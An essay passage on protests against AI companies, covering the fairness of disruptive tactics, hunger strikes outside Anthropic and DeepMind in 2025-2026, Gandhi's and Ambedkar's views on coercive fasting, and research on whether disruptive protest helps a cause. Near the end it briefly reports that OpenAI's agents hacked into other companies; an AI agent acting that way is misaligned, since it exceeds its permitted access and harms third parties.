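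A decision by Congress would still leave out most of the people at risk. Someone in Kenya would die in the same catastrophe as someone in California but has no vote in American elections, and future generations can't vote anywhere. Protesters can remind voters of these people's interests, but they can't assume that everyone abroad agrees with them. Many people in poor countries might accept some risk for better medicine and faster growth, and a permanent ban would impose a choice on them too.

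### Who should bear the cost?

Even if disobedience is justified in principle, it can burden the wrong people. Climate activists have faced this problem repeatedly. In 2008 some occupied Stansted Airport near London, and airlines cancelled 56 flights. The philosopher Piero Moraro defended the protest, arguing that it made passengers consider a question more important than their journeys but left them free to make up their own minds.

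Lai and Lim (2023) argue in *Environmental Activism and the Fairness of Costs Argument for Uncivil Disobedience* that telling stranded passengers they are now better informed does not explain why they in particular should lose their holiday. They propose fairness as a better explanation. Citizens put up with some burdens from imperfect laws for the sake of living together, so they can fairly be expected to put up with some burdens from efforts to improve those laws. But people who have created an injustice or profit from it should bear more of the burden.

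Lai and Lim think that some protests can be fairer, although they are less civil by Rawls's standards, because the costs fall on the businesses involved. One of their examples is from Australia, where activists from Frontline Action on Coal locked themselves to drilling rigs and blocked trains serving a coal mine. The activists made no apology, and a rail contractor sued five of them for 375,000 Australian dollars. In contrast, when members of Extinction Rebellion climbed on top of a train in east London during the morning rush hour in October 2019, they infuriated the commuters, who were among the people least responsible for climate change.

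On this argument, Stop AI chose its targets better when it moved from the road outside OpenAI to the company's gate. A company that chooses to build a dangerous technology is more responsible for it than the drivers passing its office. Private companies can be proper targets for disobedience, and several philosophers accept banks, factory farms and laboratories as such. The Washington sit-in was less precisely targeted, since other tenants shared the lobby.

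Responsibility is harder to assign to people outside a company's leadership. Lai and Lim think that people can bear some responsibility for an unfair arrangement merely by benefiting from it, even innocently. That might include anyone who uses a chatbot at work, or a teacher whose pension fund buys Anthropic's shares. The protesters at Nasdaq treated teachers in that position as victims. Lai and Lim can answer that the burden placed on someone should match how much they contributed and gained, which for the teacher would be very little.

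Lim (2023), in *The Legitimate Targets of Political Resistance*, gives a stricter account, modelled on the ethics of self-defence. Many protests try to stop an injustice as well as complain about it, and Lim argues that these should target the harmful activities of the people responsible for it. Responsibility depends on how much people contribute to the harm and how freely they choose to, so an AI company's chief executive would qualify as a target far more easily than its receptionist. Even the chief executive keeps some rights, perhaps including the right to be left alone at home, so the office is a more suitable place to protest than the house.

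Defensive action must meet three further tests. The burden on the target must be proportionate to the injustice and no greater than necessary, and the action must have a reasonable prospect of ending or reducing the injustice. If the companies are endangering everyone, blocking their doors is a proportionate burden. The last test is hard for an office blockade to meet, because a blockade barely affects the companies' work.

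Blockading a data centre where models are trained would come closer to real defence, but it could interrupt services for hospitals or other customers who share the building and have nothing to do with superintelligence. Blockading the office disturbs fewer outsiders, but the protesters have to justify it mainly as a way of getting attention.

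## Is a hunger strike civil disobedience, and is it fair pressure?

A hunger strike outside an AI company is usually not civil disobedience, because refusing food on a public pavement breaks no law. It can still be unfair if the striker in effect threatens to die unless someone else gives in. Most people who have fasted outside AI companies did not make that threat. They risked their health, and there is little sign that any company changed its plans as a result.

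### Three fasts in September 2025

Reichstadter, then 45, stopped eating after dinner on 31 August 2025 and set up a folding chair outside Anthropic's San Francisco office the next day. He took water, vitamins and electrolytes but no calories, according to The San Francisco Standard's *Hunger strikers in SF and London*. He gave a security guard in the lobby a letter asking Dario Amodei for a meeting, and planned to fast until Amodei agreed to one. He also wanted Anthropic to stop endangering lives by developing AI and to use its resources to end the global race through international negotiations. He wanted Amodei to explain why he believed he had the right to risk other people's lives.

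Amodei did not meet Reichstadter, who ended his hunger strike after 30 days. In a closing statement quoted by UnHerd, Reichstadter called the companies' work a "malignant conspiracy" that governments were protecting.

A few days after Reichstadter began his fast, Trazzi, a former AI safety researcher from France, began one outside Google DeepMind in London to support him, but asked for much less. *Hunger strike #2, this time in front of DeepMind* (Remmelt, 2025) reposted Trazzi's statement, which called on DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, to say publicly that the company would halt development of frontier models if all other major AI companies agreed to do so.

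Some press reports confused the two demands. The San Francisco Standard wrote that Reichstadter was also asking for a conditional halt, though he had called on Anthropic to stop immediately. The summary above Trazzi's own account, *I'm on a hunger strike outside DeepMind's office in London* (2025), left out his condition. The condition matters because with it, DeepMind could have agreed to his demand without falling behind any rival.

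Denys Sheremet flew in from Amsterdam to join Trazzi, made the same demand and said he would stay for one to three weeks. Trazzi gave up after about a week, when he fainted and two doctors advised him to stop. Sheremet carried on, but he too had stopped by the time Reichstadter finished (Davis, 2026, *A Hunger Strike Against Self-Improving AI Is Happening*).

Neither company responded to the strikers, according to UnHerd, but Trazzi said that people from Google and DeepMind had stopped to support him. He also reportedly spoke with David Silver, one of DeepMind's best-known researchers, who was vaguely sympathetic.

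### City Hall and Anthropic, autumn 2026

In September 2026 Reichstadter went on hunger strike again, this time at San Francisco City Hall. Trazzi organised a march there that month to ask the mayor and the Board of Supervisors to declare an AI emergency and enforce a pause on frontier development in the city. Elected officials are in one way better targets for a fast than company executives, because they are supposed to answer to the public. But a city has little obvious power over models trained in data centres elsewhere.

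Elliot Callender began his fast outside Anthropic on 23 November 2026, four days after the company's shares started trading. By his own count he was on his fifth day on 27 November. Some reports published that day said it was his third, probably based on an update two days old. A second protester, Sky Parker, joined him for a planned four-day fast, and on Thanksgiving several people sat with him around a table of empty plates.

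Of Callender's eight conditions for ending the strike, four ask somebody to act, according to TechSpot:

- Anthropic puts a warning headed "AI might kill everyone" on all its products.
- Anthropic halts all its AI research, development and training, and spends at least 80 per cent of its cash and revenue on lobbying for a treaty.
- Governments ratify a treaty that halts further AI development.
- California or the federal government uses executive powers to halt recursive self-improvement in the country.

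The other four are reasons for him to give up. He would stop if his health fell below limits he had set, if civil infrastructure collapsed for more than 72 hours, if someone proposed a credible new framework for understanding how agents make decisions, or if he found a better use for his time, such as work on improving human cognition.

The warning label is the only demand that Anthropic could easily meet by itself. TechSpot pointed out that the company had already told investors something similar in its prospectus, so Callender was asking it to be equally frank with its customers. Anthropic would presumably reply that investors expect a prospectus to list everything that might go wrong, but that chatbot users would read the same words as a prediction. The company did not immediately respond when Davis asked about the protest.

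On 30 November, the eighth day of the fast, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. He said the company wanted time to improve its security and the model's alignment, and that no safety incident had prompted the delay (Wright, 2026, *Anthropic Delays Next AI Model Training as Sabotage Allegations Swirl*). The announcement didn't connect the delay to the man fasting outside. The delay didn't meet any of his conditions, and Pho found him still fasting on 2 December, the tenth day.

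### Lawful, but not just another vigil

A hunger striker could commit civil disobedience by fasting in a company's lobby and refusing to leave, but the crime would be the trespass, not the fast.

A hunger strike nevertheless has much in common with civil disobedience as Rawls and King described it. It is public, conscientious and nonviolent towards others, and the protester willingly suffers for it. Hunger strikers decide for themselves how much to suffer, rather than leaving a court to set their punishment as people who block doors do, and the harm can be far worse than the 14 days in jail that Kaufmyn received.

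Philosophers who write about hunger strikes mostly have prisoners in mind. Candice Delmas has defended a prisoner's right to hunger strike as a right to resist, and not only as free speech or a refusal of medical treatment. Her argument suits people who have almost no other way to protest, but it applies poorly to Reichstadter, who was free to march, lobby, publish and sue, and who had blockaded a company when he thought those were not enough. He doesn't need a special right to fast on a pavement, but he can't claim that he had no other way to protest.

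### What a month without food can prove

The simplest defence of a hunger strike is that it shows the striker is sincere. Anyone can post online that AI will kill everyone, but few people would go hungry for 30 days over something they did not believe. This evidence is useful because critics often suspect that people who warn about AI have something to sell, and a hunger striker plainly has no competing model to promote.

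However, a fast is evidence about the striker's beliefs, not about AI. Reichstadter had already fasted for 14 days in April 2022 to press the mayor of Miami-Dade County to declare a climate emergency. A supporter could say that he takes every serious danger seriously, and a sceptic might conclude that he is prone to hunger strikes, but neither would learn much about whether Anthropic's next model is safe.

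Reichstadter also hoped to reach the consciences of the people walking past him. He told Sheremet the biblical story of Sodom, in which God agrees to spare the city if ten righteous people can be found there, and said, "Let's see if there are 10 people of integrity at Anthropic." An appeal to conscience leaves the decision with the listener, since an employee who saw him and reconsidered the work might either resign or stay.

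But a hunger strike puts pressure on people even if they find the argument unconvincing, because most of us would do a good deal to stop someone starving outside our window. Callender was open about wanting this kind of pressure. He thought that a fast of 40 days or more would be "bad press for Anthropic", according to *Activists enter third day of hunger strike outside Anthropic's San Francisco HQ* (Ferreira, 2026).

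### Gandhi's rules for fasting

Mohandas Gandhi, the most famous political faster, worried a great deal about coercion. He wrote in 1924 that a person should fast only against someone who loved them, to reform that person and not to extort rights. His example was a son who fasts because his father drinks. He said he would not fast against General Dyer, the officer responsible for the Amritsar massacre, because Dyer regarded him as an enemy.

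Gandhi's own experience with employers was closer to the hunger strikes against AI companies. In 1918 he fasted in Ahmedabad to hold striking textile workers to their pledge not to go back until they got a pay rise. The mill owners were his friends, and they agreed to a settlement after three days. Gandhi was pleased for the workers but admitted in his autobiography that the fast had a grave defect. He thought he was entitled to plead with the owners but that fasting against them would be coercion, and he knew his hunger had affected their decision.

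In 1939 Gandhi fasted to make the ruler of the small state of Rajkot keep a promise of reform. He appealed to the British Viceroy to step in and won a ruling in his favour. He then gave up what he had won because he decided he had got it by coercion.

By these standards, all the AI strikers were wrong to fast against a company. Amodei and Hassabis were strangers to them, and Callender hoped for bad press, which is the sort of pressure Gandhi regretted in Ahmedabad. Trazzi came closest to Gandhi's ideal. He insisted that he had never portrayed Hassabis as a villain, and he asked for something he thought Hassabis already half believed in.

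Gandhi's rule is probably too strict, though. It allows fasting against friends and relations, who may well give in out of love, but forbids fasting against powerful strangers, who can easily ignore it. Someone who objects to coercion should worry more about the first case. The rule is more convincing as advice about motives: a striker should want the other person to change their mind, not just give in.

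### Ambedkar's complaint

Gandhi did not always follow his own rule, and he drew the best-known criticism of a political fast. In August 1932 the British government announced that India's "untouchables", now usually called Dalits, would elect some of their own representatives in separate electorates. B. R. Ambedkar, their most prominent leader, had argued for this because he expected that candidates who needed upper-caste votes would not defend Dalit interests. Gandhi thought separate electorates would divide Hindus permanently, and on 20 September he began a fast to the death in prison to oppose the plan.

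Ambedkar gave way within days. The Poona Pact, which he signed, gave Dalits about twice as many reserved seats in the provincial legislatures but took away their separate electorates. He later called the fast "the worst form of coercion against a helpless people". If Gandhi had died, other Hindus would have blamed the Dalits, many of whom lived in villages where they had no protection from revenge, so Ambedkar could hardly weigh the proposal on its merits.

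The case also shows that a hunger striker's sincerity is little evidence that the demand is right. Nobody seriously doubted that Gandhi was sincere, and he was ready to die for his position, but the people most affected had good reason to disagree with him.

Most of Ambedkar's complaint does not apply to the AI strikers. Gandhi, the most revered man in India, was pressuring a poor and vulnerable minority, whereas Callender is a little-known 22-year-old pressuring one of the most valuable companies in the world. If he came to serious harm, Anthropic would get very bad press, but its staff would not have to fear for their lives. The company is free to refuse, and so far it has done so without much difficulty.

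Part of the complaint about Gandhi's fast, that it took a decision about Dalits away from Dalits themselves, also applies to hunger strikes against AI companies. If a company shut down to save a striker's life, it would be deciding a question that concerns everyone on the basis of one person's health, and people who want the technology would have had no say. That is a reason to object to fasting for an end to AI development, but it hardly counts against fasting for a meeting.

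### When does a fast become blackmail?

A hunger striker threatens to harm only themselves, whereas an ordinary blackmailer threatens to harm the victim. An accusation of moral blackmail therefore has to be about guilt, with the striker telling the target that it will be to blame for the striker's death if it refuses the demand. How justified the accusation is depends mainly on what the striker demands and whether they really threaten to die.

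Suppose a tenant refuses to eat until the landlord repairs the heating. The landlord already owes the repair, so the fast mostly adds embarrassment to an existing duty. If the tenant refuses to eat until the landlord hands over the building, the landlord is right to feel blackmailed. Reichstadter's request for a meeting looks more like the demand for repairs. A company whose chief executive admits that its technology might be catastrophic arguably owes the public an explanation, and an hour's conversation would have been little trouble. Anthropic might answer that if its chief executive meets one hunger striker, several more will soon follow. Callender gave that worry some support when he said that if Anthropic put up his warning, he would take the same demand to OpenAI.

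The demand to stop developing AI is more like the example of the building. The strikers would reply that nobody is entitled to endanger everyone, so AI companies also owe it to people to stop. A hunger strike does not settle this disagreement about risk and consent, which also divides people over the blockades.

The strikers' limits on their own fasts considerably weaken the charge of unfair pressure, because a company doesn't have to choose between its business and a striker's life if he clearly means to eat again. Callender set thresholds for his health. Sheremet said beforehand that he would stay for a few weeks, and Trazzi stopped when doctors told him to. Reichstadter sounded the least willing to stop, but he too ended his strike without getting his meeting.

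Setting limits on a fast doesn't make it safe. The ten Irish republican prisoners who died on hunger strike in 1981 survived for between 46 and 73 days, and people can suffer lasting damage well before that. Callender's talk of fasting for 40 days or more should therefore alarm his friends, whatever they think of his cause.

### The argument among people who share the fear

Some of the sharpest criticism in 2025 came from people who agreed with the strikers about AI. Mikhail Samin, an AI safety advocate, wrote on a forum popular with the movement that he respected the strikers' courage but wished they had not started. He thought a hunger strike could work if it had a just demand, a wise strategy, a group of supporters and a target that would either give in or look like a villain for refusing. In his view, these strikes did not meet those conditions because AI companies would not change course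 for a few outsiders.

Samin also doubted the value of the publicity. He argued that people who hear about a hunger strike learn that somebody is very frightened, but they need to hear that many scientists share the fear, and why. Without the reasons, the striker may only make the view look more eccentric. He called the strikes "vibe-protesting", meaning that the strikers had chosen what felt right in an emergency without working out how it would help. He had spoken to Reichstadter before the fast and come away unconvinced that there was a plan.

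Trazzi answered from outside DeepMind that most of this applied to Reichstadter, not to him. He said he had a specific demand that Hassabis could reasonably accept. Business Insider had already published two pieces, and he had given three more interviews in a day. He thought the strike was relatively safe because he was watching his health and medics were nearby. He offered to discuss the results at the end of the year.

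Samin replied that a hunger strike casts its target as a villain whatever the striker says, because it suggests that the target would rather let a person suffer than agree. He also thought the conditional demand was nearly worthless in practice, because the other companies would not all stop unless the US government made them, and that Trazzi would have done better to ask Hassabis to lobby for that. Another commenter thought the same weakness made the demand clever, because DeepMind could agree while giving up almost nothing, and the campaign for a pause would gain a famous supporter.

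A critic who had talked to Trazzi beforehand put a dilemma to him. If he was not willing to die, DeepMind could ignore him. If he was willing and did die, the world would lose someone who could have done more good alive, and DeepMind should still ignore him. Trazzi apparently hoped his example would lead others to act, and Sheremet did join him. This did not reassure the critic, because new strikers unwilling to die would be just as easy to ignore, and any who were willing would be taking a bigger risk than Trazzi had.

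This dilemma assumes that a fast works only as a threat. If it works by attracting reporters and starting conversations with employees, a striker can stop after a week and still have achieved something. But then a critic can fairly ask why the striker could not attract reporters without risking their health.

Others on the forum defended risking one's life in principle. With eight billion people alive, a sacrifice that lowered the chance of human extinction by one in a billion would save about eight lives on average. Samin accepted that some sacrifices would be worth it, but he thought that most people who believe they face such a choice are mistaken. Nobody can measure an effect that small, and a death that made the movement look unhinged might raise the chance of extinction instead. One commenter added that a movement that praises self-sacrifice may attract people who are already suicidal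 and need help. These seem to be decisive reasons against a fast to the death, and good reasons for a movement to discourage even shorter fasts.

The strikes got more coverage than Samin expected. UnHerd lists Business Insider, Futurism and The Verge among the outlets that reported them. Trazzi found out within days that he had been too optimistic about safety.

### Did Hassabis give in?

In January 2026, at the World Economic Forum in Davos, the Bloomberg journalist Emily Chang asked Hassabis whether he would advocate a pause to let regulation and society catch up if every other big AI company was willing to pause. "I think so," he said. Trazzi announced that Hassabis had "finally agreed that he would pause if everyone else also paused."

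The answer was close to what Trazzi had asked for outside DeepMind four months earlier, but vaguer. Trazzi had wanted a public statement that DeepMind would halt, while Hassabis said he thought he would advocate a pause. He added that it would be no use unless the whole world agreed on at least some minimum standards, and that international cooperation was "a little bit tricky at the moment".

There is no direct evidence that the hunger strike caused Hassabis's answer. Chang's question, as reported, did not mention the strike, and neither did Hassabis. He said he was already on record about what he would like to see, and described a long-standing dream that leading scientists would collaborate on the last steps to AGI. He had talked for years about slowing down near that point. If he would have given the same answer in August 2025, before anyone had fasted, the strike did not change his view.

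The strike might have helped less directly, by making the idea of a conditional pause familiar enough for a journalist to ask about. This is plausible but unproven. Better evidence would be a statement from Chang about where the question came from, or one from someone at DeepMind who had heard Hassabis discuss the protest.

Trazzi's original case for the strike did not depend on Davos. On 8 January, about two weeks before Hassabis spoke, Trazzi released a 22-minute documentary as his answer to Samin. In *The Hunger Strike To Stop The AI Race*, Trazzi (2026) cited coverage in The Verge, The Telegraph and Sky News and support from employees inside DeepMind. He has a much stronger claim to these more modest achievements.

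It is also unclear how much the answer mattered. The journalist Robert Wright, whose newsletter is quoted in *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026), called it a pretty easy thing to say, since nobody expected all the other companies to agree soon. Samin had made much the same objection to the demand itself. The answer was still useful to the campaigners at PauseAI, who cited it before their London march in February as a sign that a pause was more likely than people might think.

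Trazzi kept asking for a firm commitment at his marches in 2026. He explained on the campaign's website that a chief executive who "expects" to do something has not committed to doing it.

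## Does disruptive protest help or harm its cause?

Disruptive protest usually attracts attention and makes the protesters less popular. Researchers disagree about whether it also reduces support for the cause, and most of their evidence comes from climate and animal-rights protests. No published experiment appears to have tested how people react to a blockade of an AI company, so nobody can say with much confidence whether the blockades have helped or harmed the campaign against superintelligence.

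People also mean different things by "help". A blockade might make the news without changing anyone's mind, or change public opinion without affecting what a company does. Legislators might act on a problem and still punish the people who drew attention to it.

### The activist's dilemma

*The activist's dilemma* (Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff, 2020) reports the best-known experiments. In six experiments, with 3,399 participants in total according to Psyciencia, people supported a movement less when its activists blocked highways, vandalised property or did other things that seemed harmful or highly disruptive. This was true of left-wing and right-wing causes, including animal rights and opposition to abortion. Participants tended to see the extreme actions as immoral and feel less connected to the activists, so they identified less with the movement. In five of the six experiments, these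 reactions also reduced their support for the cause itself.

Disruptive protest can raise awareness and put pressure on institutions even if it reduces public support. Researchers have suggested that a little-known movement might therefore use more extreme tactics at first and become more moderate as it grows. That advice seems to suit AI protesters, but it assumes that a group can change its reputation later.

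A French experiment tested protests closer to the AI sit-ins. *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement* reports how a representative sample of 8,001 people responded to one of four climate protests: a peaceful march, the occupation of an office building, a blockade of public transport or damage to infrastructure. Compared with a control group, people who read about extreme protests were less willing to join the climate movement and less supportive of the activists and of policies such as a carbon tax on fossil fuel companies, with larger drops for more extreme protests.

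Other researchers found that disruptive protest reduced support for the activists but not for their cause. Nylund and his colleagues asked 178 Australian psychology students and 511 people in Britain to read about either a peaceful rally or activists who blockaded property and sprayed it with paint. According to Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025), the researchers found no evidence that disruptive tactics reduced support for climate action or the wider movement. A survey experiment by Joly, of the Free University of Berlin, had a similar result for mass obstruction. But Nylund's samples were small enough to miss a modest fall in support that the French study could detect, so the two results may conflict less than they appear to.

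### What happens outside the laboratory

Everyone in these experiments reads about a protest, but in real life most people never hear about a peaceful march. Ozden, in *Feinberg et al., 2020*, objects that radical protests get far more coverage, so they may do more good overall even if each report of them is less persuasive.

Wider coverage helps a cause only if it makes the average reader more sympathetic. Suppose a report of a march reaches 10,000 people and wins over two in a hundred, while a report of a blockade reaches a million and wins over one in a hundred. The march gains 200 supporters and the blockade gains 10,000. But if the French results are right and the average reader of the blockade story becomes less sympathetic, a bigger audience increases the harm to the cause.

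In April 2023, Extinction Rebellion held a march at least a hundred times larger than any protest by the British climate group Just Stop Oil. Newspapers still gave more attention to Just Stop Oil's small disruptions that month, as *Assessing claims of counterproductivity of Just Stop Oil’s civil disobedience* (Berglund, Davis and Finnerty, 2026) shows. However, much of the coverage was about the protesters. The database used in the study classified the articles most often under civil unrest, followed by crime, and "tennis" came up almost as often as "climate change" because the group had disrupted Wimbledon.

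Berglund and colleagues conclude that Just Stop Oil did not turn the public or policymakers against Britain's plans to cut emissions. The group also forced politicians to talk about new oil and gas licences, which it wanted the government to stop granting. They are less sure how the protests affected support for the climate movement, or whether they led to harsher treatment of protesters.

A trial using real news stories gives the most encouraging result for disruptive activists. For *Disruptive environmental activism (2023–2025) had mixed but mainly positive effects*, Vandeweerdt and a collaborator randomly selected 100 British news articles about disruptive environmental protests. They compared 2,573 people who each read one article with 649 who read none. Readers were more likely to name the environment as one of the country's top problems. Support for three environmental policies rose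 by 3 per cent, from a baseline of 47 per cent, but the share of people who saw themselves as environmentalists fell by 5 per cent, from 54 per cent.

These results are preliminary, and nobody knows whether the effects last beyond the survey. The comparison group also read nothing, so an article about a lawful march might have reminded people about the environment just as well, though a newspaper might not have printed one. *Out of the labs and into the streets* cites a German study that followed the same people over time and found that climate concern rose by similar amounts after different types of protest. This suggests that breaking the law may add little once people have heard about the issue.

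*Radical climate protests shaped portrayals of moderate activists and reader attitudes* (Mayrhofer, Fassnacht and colleagues, 2026) offers a plausible reason why disruptive protest looks worse in laboratory experiments. Experiments mostly use invented groups and measure a first reaction, which may be annoyance, but people who hear about a real group for months can get used to it. Social Change Lab's *How do different protest tactics and messaging strategies affect attitudes towards animals* likewise reports that the backlash against disruptive animal-rights protests seems to fade.

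The more negative laboratory results may be the better guide to the effects of AI protests. Stop AI has had too little coverage for the public to get used to it. Most people have probably never heard of the group, so a report of its next blockade will give them their first impression of it, much as in an experiment.

### Do radicals help the moderates?

A group that makes itself unpopular might still help its allies. The radical flank effect is the change that a movement's radicals cause in support for its moderates. It is positive if the moderates look more reasonable by comparison and negative if the public blames them for what the radicals do.

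*Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) reports two online experiments with 2,772 people. Participants read about an animal-rights or climate group, whose tactics and aims the researchers varied, and then about a moderate group, which was described the same way each time. When the first group used radical tactics, support for the moderate climate group rose from about 69 to 73 out of 100. On a shorter scale, support for the moderate animal-rights group rose by about a quarter of a point, while support for the group using radical tactics fell by nearly a whole point.

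The radical tactics in these experiments went well beyond a sit-in. The animal-rights activists blocked traffic and office entrances and poured blood on delivery trucks, and some advocated violence. The climate activists threw stones and bottles at oil company employees' cars. A milder protest might create less contrast. The researchers also acknowledge that reading about the two groups in quick succession made a contrast more likely.

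In the same research, support for the animal-rights group fell by about one point when it used radical tactics, but by nearly two when it demanded a complete end to eating animals instead of better farm conditions. Radical demands did not reliably increase support for the moderate groups. Stop AI's demands are at least as sweeping, so they may reduce its support more than its blockades do.

The best evidence from a real protest concerns Just Stop Oil's week of disruption on the M25, the motorway around London, in November 2022. Ostarek and colleagues (2024) surveyed 1,415 people before and after the protest. People who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil also tended to identify more with Friends of the Earth, a moderate environmental group, and to support it more.

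This is suggestive, but people who followed the news about climate change that week might have warmed to Friends of the Earth anyway. Some may also have exaggerated how much they knew, since 92 per cent claimed to have heard of Just Stop Oil. Berglund and colleagues say that surveys around real events give very little support to the radical flank effect. The French experiment tested for the effect and found none.

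In Germany, Mayrhofer and colleagues used a language model to classify 2,376 news articles and 225,121 readers' comments about Fridays for Future, which organises lawful climate marches, and Last Generation, which blocked roads. Articles were more favourable to Fridays for Future when Last Generation had been in the news more during the previous 30 days. Comments in left-leaning outlets were also more favourable to Fridays for Future, but those in right-leaning outlets were more hostile. These patterns did not last over longer periods.

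PauseAI can benefit from this effect only if people know it is separate from Stop AI. Participants in the experiments read a clear description of each group, but a newspaper reader sees two organisations with similar names and demands. Someone who has heard of neither could easily take them for the same group and blame PauseAI for the blockades.

Insulate Britain is a more encouraging example. It blocked major roads to demand better home insulation, and the public disliked it. But Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* reports that Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies protest movements, credits the group with greatly raising the profile of home insulation, and that more moderate groups then won policy changes. Those groups already had proposals that a government could adopt fairly easily, whereas a worldwide halt to frontier AI would be much harder to arrange.

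### Can disruption look constructive?

Disruption may work better when people think the protesters want to solve a problem. Shuman, Saguy and colleagues (2021), in *Disrupting the system constructively*, ran five studies with 3,650 people on conflicts between an advantaged and a disadvantaged group. They compared nonviolent protest that broke the usual rules with ordinary protest, violent protest and no protest. Nonviolent rule-breaking was the most effective at winning concessions from members of the advantaged group who resisted change. They think it succeeded because it put pressure on people while showing constructive intentions.

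The February 2025 blockade was disruptive and peaceful, but its demand that OpenAI close was unlikely to look constructive. A request for a conditional pause probably looks more constructive, but the people who have made it have mostly marched or fasted instead of blocking doors.

These findings may not carry over to AI protests. In Shuman's studies one group had advantages that another lacked, while AI protesters say that everyone is in danger, including the companies' staff. In Shuman's later work on the Black Lives Matter protests, disruption increased support for policy changes because people wanted their lives to return to normal, according to the University of Groningen (2022). Four people sitting outside Anthropic disrupt hardly anyone's life, so their protest may not have this effect.

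### Why the famous success rates don't apply

Activists often cite *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), in which the political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan compare 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006. They report that 53 per cent of the nonviolent campaigns succeeded, against 26 per cent of the violent ones.

These were mass campaigns to overthrow a government, expel an occupier or win territory. They often succeeded because so many people took part that soldiers, officials and business leaders stopped obeying the regime. A dozen people at an office door can't bring that about. Chenoweth later found that governments rarely survive when 3.5 per cent of the population joins a campaign. In the United States that would be about 12 million people, whereas the largest demonstration at Anthropic drew a little over 100.

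The figures also exclude most failures of the kind AI protesters should worry about. A campaign needed at least 1,000 participants to be included, so small groups that protested for a few years and then disappeared don't lower the success rate. And because the figures compare nonviolent campaigns with violent ones, they give AI protesters a good reason not to take up arms but don't show whether an illegal sit-in works better than a lawful march.

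### A public that is wary but not very interested

Most Americans already agree with part of the protesters' message. In a September poll of 2,140 adults, 64 per cent said AI was developing too quickly and 8 per cent too slowly (AP-NORC, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026). About eight in ten thought it very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control (Ortutay and Sanders, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, 2026). In an April survey, most voters said they would choose stricter rules even if China might take the lead (Change Research, *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, 2026).

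A September poll in CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it, although most were worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. The permanent ban Stop AI seeks goes well beyond what they want, while a conditional pause is much closer to it.

AI is also a low priority for most voters. Blue Rose Research (2026) surveyed 8,559 people in January and ranked AI 29th of 39 issues, though it had risen in importance more than any other issue in the previous year. Boffa, Levi and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy and found that respondents knew little about AI but were widely pessimistic about its effect on jobs.

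An AI blockade has one advantage over a climate blockade because fewer people have already thought about the issue. Nearly everyone in Britain had heard of climate change before Just Stop Oil existed, so the group could do little to make people aware of it. Many people who are wary of AI have not given the danger much thought, and a dramatic protest might prompt them to, even if they dislike the protesters.

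But extinction may be the wrong subject for such a protest. In March 2026, Social Change Lab ran a randomised trial in which 3,467 British adults read about different harms from AI. According to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* (2026), human extinction did least to make people willing to act, scoring 14 out of 100. The trial tested messages, not protest tactics, so it can't show whether a blockade makes a message more or less effective. The results suggest that the New York protesters, who talked about pensions and jobs, had an easier subject.

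Blockades could also turn AI into a partisan issue. Boffa and colleagues note that AI has not yet become strongly polarising. In the AP-NORC poll, majorities in both parties thought that AI was moving too fast (54 per cent of Republicans and 76 per cent of Democrats). If conservatives come to see AI protest as another left-wing cause, as right-leaning German readers seemed to see climate protest, the campaign could lose supporters. Any law to slow AI would probably need some conservative votes.

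### A few companies and their staff

AI protesters can go directly to the few companies they blame. People dislike protests that seem to harm others, so the backlash should be smaller than when climate protesters block a motorway. It may not disappear, because the occupation in the French experiment also took place in an office.

A protest's effect on AI company staff may matter more than its effect on the public. Frontier AI companies depend on a fairly small number of hard-to-replace researchers, and the July 2026 petition showed that many employees share some of the protesters' worries. If a protest persuaded even a few senior researchers to resign or speak up, it could affect a company more than a small change in the polls would. Scientists who join protests might also convince the public. *Out of the labs and into the streets* cites earlier research by Friedman in which people thought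 a risk was greater when a scientist committed civil disobedience over it. Jacob Coxon's presence outside Anthropic might have had that effect, although Coxon was not reported among those arrested.

A blockade could also put off employees who privately sympathize with the protesters. They may not want to support people who stop them getting to work, and some may be afraid of protesters after the threats that closed OpenAI's offices in November 2025. Reactions to the sit-in at Anthropic's New York office were mixed, and most OpenAI staff would not have seen the February 2025 blockade because it was on a Saturday. Nobody appears to have surveyed employees about the protests.

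### What have the blockades changed?

The blockades have won some press coverage, but much less than Just Stop Oil's protests did. Just Stop Oil got a lot more publicity from its trials and prison sentences, whereas the start of Wynd Kaufmyn's trial went almost unnoticed. Her jail term and the arrests at Anthropic's stock market listing attracted more interest, though reporters were covering the listing anyway.

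Public opinion has moved in the protesters' direction, but probably not because of them. A Quinnipiac poll in March 2026 found that 55 per cent of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, up 11 points since the previous April, according to Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026). Stop AI was blockading OpenAI's offices around that time, but few people had heard of it, and the same poll found growing fears about jobs and education. The September polls came after OpenAI's agents had hacked into other companies and hundreds of insiders had asked for help in slowing down, and either event would explain public concern better than a sit-in.

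There is no good evidence that any blockade has changed a company's conduct, beyond making it call the police or tighten security. The strongest claim for any AI protest is that a hunger strike influenced Demis Hassabis's remarks about a pause. That claim is unproven, and the hunger strike was lawful.

The effect on legislation is harder to judge, because bills to regulate AI have many causes. Berglund and colleagues cite research on American environmental, antinuclear and peace movements which found that protest rarely changed policy without favourable public opinion and political allies, but could contribute when it had both. AI protesters have favourable public opinion and are beginning to gain political allies. That makes this a better time for protest than 2024, though lawful protest should benefit as much as disruptive protest.

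### Which way does the evidence point?

The blockades have probably made Stop AI less popular among people who know about them, since nearly every experiment on disruptive protest suggests this effect. Their effect on overall support for slowing AI could be positive or negative, but it is probably very small because so few people have noticed them. If a future blockade became as famous as the M25 protests, the effect would be larger, but its direction would still be uncertain.

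This uncertainty is a problem for both sides of the moral argument. As with the hunger strikes, a blockade meant to make extinction slightly less likely could make it slightly more likely, in this case by alienating a few important allies. Critics who say that the blockades obviously backfire also claim more than the evidence shows.

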